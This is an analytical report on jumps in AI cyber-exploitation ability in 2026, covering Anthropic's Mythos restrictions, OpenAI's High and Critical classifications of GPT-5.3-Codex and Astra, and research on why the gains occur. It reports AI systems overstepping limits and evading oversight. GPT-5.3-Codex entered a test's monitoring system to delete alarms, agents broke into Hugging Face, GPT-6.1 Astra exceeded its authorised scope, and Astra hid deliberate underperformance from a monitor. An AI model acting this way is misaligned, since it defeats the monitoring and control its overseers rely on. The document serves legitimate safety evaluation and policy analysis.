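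Anthropic states in the system card that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, under which it judged catastrophic risk to remain low. So its staff decided that general release was too dangerous after seeing what the model could do, not because it had crossed a cyber threshold set in advance. Z.ai did not act on such a threshold either. Anthropic's staff at least made that judgement before anyone outside a small circle could use the model, but the policy would not have required a more hurried management to do the same.

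Anthropic gave the partners a model with few technical limits. It monitored their use with classifiers that flag three kinds of activity: plainly malicious work such as writing computer worms, risky work with some legitimate uses such as building exploits, and common work such as looking for vulnerabilities. It did not block flagged requests, because the partners needed the same functions for defence. For models on general release, it planned to block plainly malicious work and usually risky work too.

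Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and its value depends on how long that lasted. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to 12 months. Z.ai's weights for GLM-5.3 were due about three months later. If that model counts as comparable, the predicted wait was too long, and Glasswing's partners had less than five months before anyone could download a similar model.

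### The objections

According to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, wrote that a growing number of people wondered whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf". He argued that the company would lose credibility if the threats did not materialise. The suspicion was reasonable while nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic, because warning about a product's power also advertises it.

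The security blog flyingpenguin made a more detailed case in *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, which traces the history of one flaw that Anthropic used to demonstrate the model. The developers of the FreeBSD operating system fixed the flaw on 26 March. Three days later, and more than a week before the launch, an outside project asked Claude to build an exploit for it, and Claude did. The post also notes that in February Anthropic reported more than 500 serious flaws, apparently found with Opus 4.6.

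This shows that finding serious flaws was not new with Mythos Preview, and Carlini and colleagues make the same point when they urge defenders to use models that anyone can buy. It is a weaker argument about exploits, because the outside project started from a flaw that was already public, and the blog reports in an update that Nicholas Carlini had used Mythos Preview to find that flaw. One exploit from an older model also does not rule out a large difference in success rates.

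Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected about 15 cyber benchmarks to examine the charge of hype, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. This answers the charge fairly well, although Anthropic supplied part of the evidence. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, and that the benchmark's creators then verified the results and records. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. AISI's tests don't have this weakness, and they also showed a large improvement in multi-step attacks.

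The blog's second complaint was that the launch lacked openness. flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?* contrasts it with a US government competition in which programs found 54 flaws in four hours under public rules, and with the company AISLE, which found 12 previously unknown flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL and published its method. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but that reason does not apply to the make-up of the training data or the research behind the model's general gains. Outsiders would need both to check the claim about the origin of its cyber capabilities.

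The blog's title also alludes to the concentration of access. The Decoder reported that about 50 companies had the model, and three of the launch partners sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Small firms and most public bodies had to wait. Anthropic could reply that repairs to Linux or a major browser protect everyone who uses them, and it invited open-source maintainers to apply. But a hospital's or small company's own software doesn't benefit unless somebody with access decides to examine it.

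On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic widened access by expanding its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply to the program for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. This application process replaces the list of chosen partners, and members of Glasswing will move to the level called Specialized Access.

### One model under two names

Meanwhile, Anthropic had found a way to offer a model of this class to the general public. The system card for its June 2026 release describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same new model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5, the general-use version, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber blocks, so Anthropic restricts who can use it.

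Fable 5 still has the skill, but the safeguards are meant to keep users from reaching it. According to CyberScoop, the older Opus 4.8 may answer cybersecurity questions instead. Anthropic admitted that it had made the filters stricter than ideal and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. It wanted to relax them as they improved.

This approach works only if the filters hold and nobody steals the weights. After internal and external testing, Anthropic judged breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Z.ai could not have used this approach for GLM-5.3 while publishing the model's weights.

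Anthropic set looser limits for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5 got roughly the same safeguards as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it was far less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. Claude Opus 5, released in July, got Fable 5's safeguards, except that users may look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to SecurityWeek, the safeguards still block searching for flaws in compiled programs, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a live system) and writing exploits. The rule separates finding flaws from exploiting them, and lets developers inspect code they have. Attackers can inspect open-source code too, but would need another tool to build the exploit.

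### Training the skill down

Filters leave a model's abilities intact, but Anthropic has also tried to weaken them. It released Opus 4.7 in April, soon after Glasswing. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while preserving its other capabilities.

At first sight, the ExploitGym results suggest that this worked. Opus 4.7 built seven exploits of the assigned flaws, against 15 for Opus 4.6. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. Counting exploits of other flaws too, Opus 4.7 built nine and Opus 4.6 built 36, a gap that chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi says Opus 4.7 was the better model in other respects, and reads Anthropic's tests as showing similar cyber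 ability in the two.

However, Opus 4.7 often gave up early in those tests, so training may have made it less persistent without removing the knowledge. The reduction was also uneven, since Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one particular contract in the smart-contract test.

If Opus 4.7 still built exploits poorly when pushed to continue, and a little extra training did not restore the skill, that would show that a developer can separate exploit building from programming. If a few reminders restored the skill, Anthropic would have made the model safer for casual use but would have done little to stop a determined attacker.

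With later models, Anthropic took the milder approach of leaving out cyber training. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic did this for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and that Opus 5's cyber performance rose anyway. In a test based on OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 produced only four working exploits to Mythos 5's 13. If the two models were equally good at exploitation, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic attributes any cyber skill to general gains and describes the model as substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws.

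According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it created this gap deliberately by not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that Mythos Preview learned to build exploits without explicit training. Mythos 5 may have received some offensive training, since the claim about Mythos Preview does not cover its successor. Or exploitation may require a higher level of general ability than Opus 5 has, in which case withholding the training may have contributed little to the gap.

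The gap persisted in the next release. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

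## OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra: release by capability threshold

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because its staff judged the model too dangerous to release, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights without saying which results would extend the delay. OpenAI had set thresholds in advance in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe risks from AI first published in December 2023. In 2026 it applied both of the framework's cyber levels for the first time, High in February and Critical in September.

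### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, covers only huge harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter to real attackers.

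A model is Critical if, without human help, it can build working zero-day exploits for flaws of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI says High capability makes existing threats considerably worse, while Critical capability may create a new one.

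Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards against misuse and stronger security around the model. It also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the standard those safeguards should meet. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified that standard, but it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

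OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set beforehand, and checks the results with "deep dives", such as expert attacks or outside evaluations. It is supposed to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and to treat the result as the minimum the model can do. Passing the tests does not by itself determine the model's classification. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence, recommends a classification, and assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. Top management then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

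The framework also applies to minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which would cover a case like GLM-5.3. If OpenAI's forecasts indicate a severe risk during development, it has to choose a checkpoint to assess before training finishes.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's system card, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future. By December, it was planning as though each new model could cross it.

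OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, writing on X that the model "hits" High.

Three tests influenced OpenAI's judgement: a set of professional capture-the-flag exercises; CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in web applications; and Cyber Range, OpenAI's own test, in which it must attack simulated networks. OpenAI chose them to match three skills it had found in every past incident of severe harm it studied: discovering exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

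Its improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex was uneven. The two did equally well on the capture-the-flag exercises. On CVE-Bench the score rose from 87% to 90%, about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. On Cyber Range, where a model passes a scenario by completing it at least once in 16 tries, passes rose from eight to 12 of the 15 scenarios.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High, and it measured consistency with CVE-Bench. The change to High may therefore have depended on about three attempts. The gain on Cyber Range is better evidence of progress, because GPT-5.3-Codex completed an attack without the hints that its predecessors had needed. It also exploited mistakes in the test. In one scenario, it set off too many alarms to be allowed to finish, so it got into the monitoring system and deleted the alarms.

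Outside results gave OpenAI good reason to be unsure. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multistage attacks in CyScenarioBench. On Irregular's smaller challenges, it did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 at exploitation and network attacks, although Irregular ran the two models with different software. OpenAI considered passing its three tests necessary but not sufficient for High.

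Despite the classification, OpenAI let anyone with an account use the model's cyber skills by default, but people who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and sent some risky ones to a weaker model. AISI needed only about ten hours to find a method that got past these safeguards for many harmful requests, though not on every try. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because its monitoring could catch people who got past the refusals.

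### GPT-5.6 Sol: the same label, a much stronger model

OpenAI also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High rather than Critical. In Irregular's tests, Sol completed six of ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none. Even if the scenarios changed somewhat between tests, the High label covered two very different levels of skill. The improvement fits the trend OpenAI had forecast in December, so it is hard to call unexpected.

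OpenAI strengthened its safeguards within the High level. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity as well as its text for signs of cyber abuse. This was sensible because the framework has no level between High and Critical, so the label alone would not have prompted any change.

SEC-bench Pro, one of the tests in Sol's system card, measures whether a model can find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines. Its public grader did not reliably detect whether the model had triggered the intended flaw. OpenAI later added an AI agent to check the cause of each crash.

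### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It describes "significant advancements" in programming and cybersecurity but does not call them planned or surprising.

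OpenAI had expected its models' cyber skills to keep growing but was not fully ready for this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter security controls it now required. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

The framework had called for a complete halt until OpenAI specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical, and that its new controls were the missing standards. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further to cover these safeguards, but it had not yet done so.

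Training had already slowed because of a separate event in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause affected some of its training. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August while it set higher standards for safety and security.

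OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's memory of known flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it exploited a different one it remembered. OpenAI also allowed five attempts at each bug instead of the usual three.

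To reduce the role of memory, OpenAI built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still ran its own code much more often than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Other tests also show a large difference between the models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without their source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
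| Sandbox Bench: attacking software of the kind OpenAI uses to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios completed at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI ran the first two tests and Irregular ran the others. Irregular's average is useful because a model that completes nine of ten scenarios at least once can still fail often; Astra failed about two attempts in five.

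The evidence closest to the definition of Critical came from tests by OpenAI's experts. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser or operating system, and ordinary research tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a complete exploit chain for the browser, but the experts realised that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. It also took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

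These results are impressive, but it isn't clear that they cover "many" hardened systems. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also failed all seven of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, the hardest group. Seven is a small sample, but if Astra had the same 39% success rate as on the next-hardest group, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. Irregular's results suggest that the best-protected systems were still considerably harder for Astra.

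The two sets of results can both be right, because the testers chose different targets and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents. AISI's later test, in which Astra took over the Zero Energy network after being told only the goal, also supports the second route to Critical. OpenAI had to use its judgement and chose the stricter classification.

The reason Astra improved so much is less clear. The card describes Astra's training only in general terms, as reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and try different strategies. It does not specify how much of the training concerned security, so readers cannot tell whether the skill transferred from training on other tasks.

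### The staged release and Daybreak

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but held back its strongest cyber functions. Safeguards in the ordinary version block most advanced cyber work. In OpenAI's tests, that version completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploits and 7.4% of authorised attacks on a company's own systems.

Defenders need some of this work, so OpenAI planned to open Astra's stronger functions in two stages, first to a small group of testers for advanced work and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue is part of Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted users fewer restrictions. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of the proof-of-concept tasks, 76.9% of the authorised attacks, and every task in finding, analysing and repairing flaws.

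Under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks, which OpenAI considers consistent with the programme's defensive purpose. Specialists who need help with the other requests require more permissive access. Anthropic had made a similar distinction with Project Glasswing, but it gave only chosen partners access to Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI offered the general public a restricted Astra.

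OpenAI had introduced that advanced test with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. A likely reason for the separate model is that OpenAI trains its general models to refuse requests that security professionals often have to make. Under ordinary safeguards, Sol completed only 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks. With a specialised model, OpenAI can serve vetted professionals without loosening the safeguards on the version everyone else uses. Because OpenAI intended GPT-5.6-Cyber to have these skills, they are little evidence of whether general training produces such skills unexpectedly.

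The safeguards on the ordinary version held up better than Sol's, but not perfectly. Astra itself refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into harmful cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol, and further filters check what gets through. Using automated searches, OpenAI also found new ways to obtain help with exploits, which it then tried to block. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may also interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

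OpenAI limited Astra because of its capabilities, but it shelved the later GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, so OpenAI dropped a public release planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Vetting users would not have solved this problem, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage even when the user is trustworthy.

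The original Astra had done well on this point. OpenAI gave models some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that not failing such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

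### What precaution gains, and what it costs

By September, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests it had used to classify GPT-5.3-Codex as High, because scores had become too high to be informative. If it had required proof in February that the model was High, it would have had to build harder tests and, in the meantime, either delay its models or release them with weaker safeguards. Treating an uncertain case as High avoided that choice and gave OpenAI seven months of experience with cyber safeguards before it had a Critical model.

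Low scores may also become weaker evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected this in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch such behaviour if a model attempted it.

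Precautions can also burden legitimate users. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex's second-stage monitor on deliberately difficult examples, only about a quarter of the model responses it flagged were high-risk or harmful, and it missed about one in nine of the responses that were. Ordinary use contains more obvious cases, so these error rates would not apply to it directly, but they indicate how hard it is to distinguish attack from defence.

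A more serious problem is that OpenAI writes the definitions, chooses the tests and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a largely favourable review of the first version, warned that the policy relied on the company to honour its spirit, and said the Critical thresholds were too high. Under that version, OpenAI could release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was scored "medium" or lower. Under the second version, which has no such score, OpenAI decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both rules depend on the company's own estimate, but an outsider can more easily question a published score.

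OpenAI has also interpreted the rules in ways that outsiders could not have predicted. The framework's table requires safeguards against misbehaviour for large-scale internal use of any model that is High in cybersecurity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it had meant this to apply only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no robust test for such autonomy. The clarification may well reflect what the company originally intended, but it weakened the requirement just as it would first have applied.

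OpenAI has also defined High loosely. In December 2025, it described High as the ability to build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help substantially with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first part sounds much closer to the framework's definition of Critical. Such flexible terms allow a company to classify a model cautiously, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, but they could also allow it to avoid a burdensome classification.

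Competition would strengthen that temptation. The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The announcement is a useful check, but OpenAI itself would again make the central judgement about risk.

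## Why the jumps occur and whether they need scale

Z.ai, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported models that had become much better at building exploits, but none published an experiment that isolates the cause. The main candidate explanations are skill carried over from long coding tasks, training environments that reward finding loopholes, small gains at each step of an exploit that multiply across the steps, and a planning ability that appears only after enough training. Several could apply at once, but they lead to different predictions, so the available evidence can favour some over others.

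### What each explanation predicts

If skill at building exploits carries over from long coding tasks, it should improve even when a developer leaves security tasks out of training, and about as fast as skill at long programming tasks. In February 2026, AISI's doubling time for the length of cyber tasks was 4.7 months, close to the roughly 4.2 months that METR, a non-profit research group, found for software engineering, according to Help Net Security. A shared cause would explain the similar rates, but so would developers training each new model on more tasks of both kinds.

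GLM-5.3 improved modestly on an easier test and greatly on a harder one outside security as well as within it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the score rose from 81.0% to 88.2%, its odds of success were about 1.8 times those of GLM-5.2. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, they were about 8 times as high. In security, the odds rose by a factor of 1.6 on CyberGym and 4 on ExploitGym.

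Skill at ordinary coding does not automatically carry over to security work, though. In February, Zhuo and colleagues listed best scores of 78.8% for repairing ordinary bugs in SWE-bench Verified and only 28.9% for reproducing security flaws in CyberGym. They point out that CyberGym requires a model to analyse a whole project, including how data moves through it, while many repairs concern short functions. The ability to analyse whole projects may be what carries over, and short coding tasks give a model little practice at it.

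The loophole explanation is that a model that has learned to get past flawed checkers may look for similar routes in other software. If so, hacking skill should rise with the tendency to cheat and fall when the developer repairs its training environments. The evidence so far is against this. GLM-5.3 improved greatly after Z.ai had begun to block cheating during training. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits, but it did not attack the planted targets that Sol often attacked in OpenAI's tests. These cases do not rule the explanation out, because flawed environments could still have taught Astra some of its skill before other training discouraged it from misusing that skill.

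If the jumps come from small gains multiplying along a chain of steps, success at each step should improve gradually while the number of completed chains rises sharply, and the rise should be sharper for longer chains. If they come from a new planning ability, scores for partial progress should also jump, at about the same point in training, on every kind of task that needs a long plan.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning can shift models trained to reason from "procedural to strategic planning", in which they first learn to carry out steps correctly and later learn to choose between approaches. Z.ai's remark that GLM-5.3 began to form plans for complete exploit chains could reflect such a shift, or a model that had always made plans and had only now become good enough to finish them.

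Two experiments differ on whether planning is the main difficulty. *Mastermind* (2026) trains a separate planner for reproducing known flaws, on the view that choosing an approach to these tasks is harder than carrying it out. The planner writes short strategies in plain language and learns from the milestones that each attempt reaches. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that a fairly small model in a test network was limited more by the precision needed to carry out its choices than by its choice of what to try.

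Both can be right if weak models fail mostly at execution and strong ones mostly at planning. Suppose a model picks a workable plan 30% of the time and executes a workable plan successfully 5% of the time. If it starts picking workable plans twice as often, its success rate rises from 1.5% to 3%, which a test could easily miss. With 80% execution, the same improvement raises success from 24% to 48%. The model's planning would then seem to improve suddenly, although it had been improving all along.

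### How small gains multiply

Suppose that a chain has n steps and that each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The whole chain succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

so if p rises from p₁ to p₂, the chain's success rate grows by a factor of (p₂/p₁)ⁿ. If the CyberGym scores of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 stand in for p, and n is 14, then

0.772¹⁴ ≈ 2.7% and 0.845¹⁴ ≈ 9.5%

An improvement of about 9% in each step makes the whole chain 3.5 times as likely to succeed. On ExploitGym, the two models completed 29 (3.3%) and 105 (12.1%) of 869 tasks in two hours, so the second completed 3.6 times as many as the first.

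This toy calculation shows only that a rise as large as GLM-5.3's does not require an abrupt change anywhere in training. The value of 14 comes from fitting the formula to the two ExploitGym results, not from counting steps in those tasks. A CyberGym score is not a per-step probability, and ExploitGym begins after the stage that CyberGym tests. Real steps also differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry them.

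Models not used in the fit provide a rough check. The table uses the scores in Z.ai's model card, which lists results under Fable 5 that the company's documentation attributes to Mythos 5. The table also assumes that every model attempted the same 869 tasks.

| Model | CyberGym score | ExploitGym tasks the toy predicts | Tasks completed in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 23 | 29 |
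| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 38 | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 82 | 105 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 71 | 216 |
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 73 | 181 |

The toy model predicts Kimi K3's result well but does badly on the two closed models, which reproduce flaws no better than GLM-5.3 but complete about twice as many exploits. The later steps must therefore have their own success rates, which a CyberGym score doesn't measure. Assuming 14 steps for every model, the shares of tasks completed imply per-step reliabilities of 78% for GLM-5.2, 86% for GLM-5.3, 89% for Fable 5 and 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Small differences per step still multiply into large gaps in completed exploits, but those differences must come from building exploits rather than reproducing flaws.

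ExploitBench gives partial credit for each of its 16 flags. If each flag depended on the one before, and a model had the same chance p of getting each, it would reach p + p² + … + p¹⁶ flags on average. Raising p from 0.772 to 0.845, as the GLM models did on CyberGym, would increase that sum from 3.3 to 5.1, or by about half. Their actual ExploitBench score more than doubled, so the CyberGym improvement is too small to account for it, even when compounded across the flags. GLM-5.3 may have improved more at the later stages than at reproducing flaws, or it may have given up less often.

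### Whether the metric creates the jump

Researchers had argued about sudden abilities in language models for several years before GLM-5.3. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

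Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might only look sudden because of the choice of measure. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer is exactly right, jump sharply as models grow, while finer measures of the same models, such as the probability they give to each correct token, change smoothly and predictably. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates the objection with a measure of the form xⁿ, which can seem to leap when researchers have only a few points on the curve, even if x is rising steadily. The chain arithmetic above has the same form, and for GLM there are only two points.

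The objection has not ended the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, falls to a certain threshold. The threshold remained under finer measures. They therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pre-training loss lack and models with lower loss have.

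GLM-5.3's exploit building is not emergent under either definition, because GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model and therefore have the same size and final pre-training loss. The dispute over emergence is about what happens as base models grow or improve. A threshold in post-training would be a separate phenomenon and would need its own evidence. The warning that all-or-nothing measures can make gradual improvement look sudden still applies, because ExploitGym counts only finished exploits.

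One question in the 2025 survey is whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. For cyberattacks, the answer depends on what the measurement is for. An attacker who completes 13 steps of a 14-step chain may gain nothing, so a jump in completed chains matters to defenders even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. But a company that counted only finished exploits could see scores near zero for months and then be sincerely surprised by a jump, even though nothing in the model had changed abruptly.

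### Training models to attack

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) continued the reinforcement learning of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, with the software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but could not build one like it from scratch.

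The training set contained 264 capture-the-flag challenges, drawn mostly from high-school and college competitions. The model worked in a command line with security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The training had little effect. The model's score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI did not consider to have High cyber capability, on every cyber test. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The team also tried having gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it choose the best of several possible actions at each step. Neither added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model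 would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

The training method was probably not broken, since gpt-oss's scores rose substantially when the researchers also trained it on biology. Those scores rose partly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a browser better. Neither change could help much in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the test tasks and browsing seldom turned up anything useful. Most of the cybersecurity failures came from general weaknesses: the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

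This supports the carry-over explanation indirectly, because a model that lacks the general skills for long tasks seems to gain little from practising security puzzles. But 264 puzzles is little practice compared with the GLM-5 Team's more than 10,000 environments. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their set was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their result is also from 2025, and they warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

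A much cheaper experiment produced a much larger gain. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved the performance of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, on high-school hacking challenges by more than 40% over its starting score of 58%. This took eight hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, and cost less than $36.

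Most of this gain came from using the model differently, by giving it more attempts and more turns or having it rewrite its own instructions after a failure. The starting score counted one attempt and the best results counted several, so part of the gain comes simply from extra tries. According to the paper, an attacker can keep retrying only where the target can be reset, as with a file on the attacker's own machine. A live system that locks accounts after repeated failures may allow only one real attempt.

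They also trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at practice challenges. Five passes through this set improved its results on challenges it had not seen. With ten passes, its attempts became more alike, which made repeated tries less useful. The Qwen result is consistent with the gpt-oss result because Qwen started with plenty of room to improve on easy challenges, whereas gpt-oss had already had extensive training in long tasks and faced professional challenges.

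By 2026, small teams had gone further. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) describes how seven people trained three open-weight models on coding, flaw-finding, exploit-building and other security tasks. CyberGym scores improved by an average of 23.76%, and capture-the-flag scores improved by 10.49%. The best model solved 63.24% of CyberGym and ranked tenth on its public leaderboard on 1 September 2026. Anthropic reported 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so on this test the seven-person team was only about seven months behind one of the largest developers.

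Li and colleagues argue that small teams are limited less by the size of their models than by the cost of environments, the difficulty of giving reliable feedback over many turns, and access to strong teachers, which are more capable models that supply examples for smaller ones. The need for teachers weakens the argument that scale matters less, because someone first had to build them. Small teams can get some of the benefits of scale second-hand. The experiment also can't test whether skills from other tasks carry over to security, since security tasks were a large part of the training.

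*CyberFactory* (2026) provides an open recipe for such training, from collecting data to the finished model, along with a model called OpenAegis. It argues that letting a model make more attempts is not enough, and that the training also needs guidance from security knowledge. This is in tension with Anthropic's account that Mythos Preview learned to build exploits without explicit training. Large models may pick up the necessary knowledge from pre-training, while smaller ones need help to find or use it.

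Other work on small models focuses on the stages before exploitation. *Antares* (2026) trains compact models to locate flaws in large code bases, first with worked examples and then with the group method of reinforcement learning. It also points to a 500-task test in which models must find flaws without being told where to look. Better results on that test would help defenders but would be little evidence of whether a small model can learn to chain exploits together.

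### More computing at the time of use

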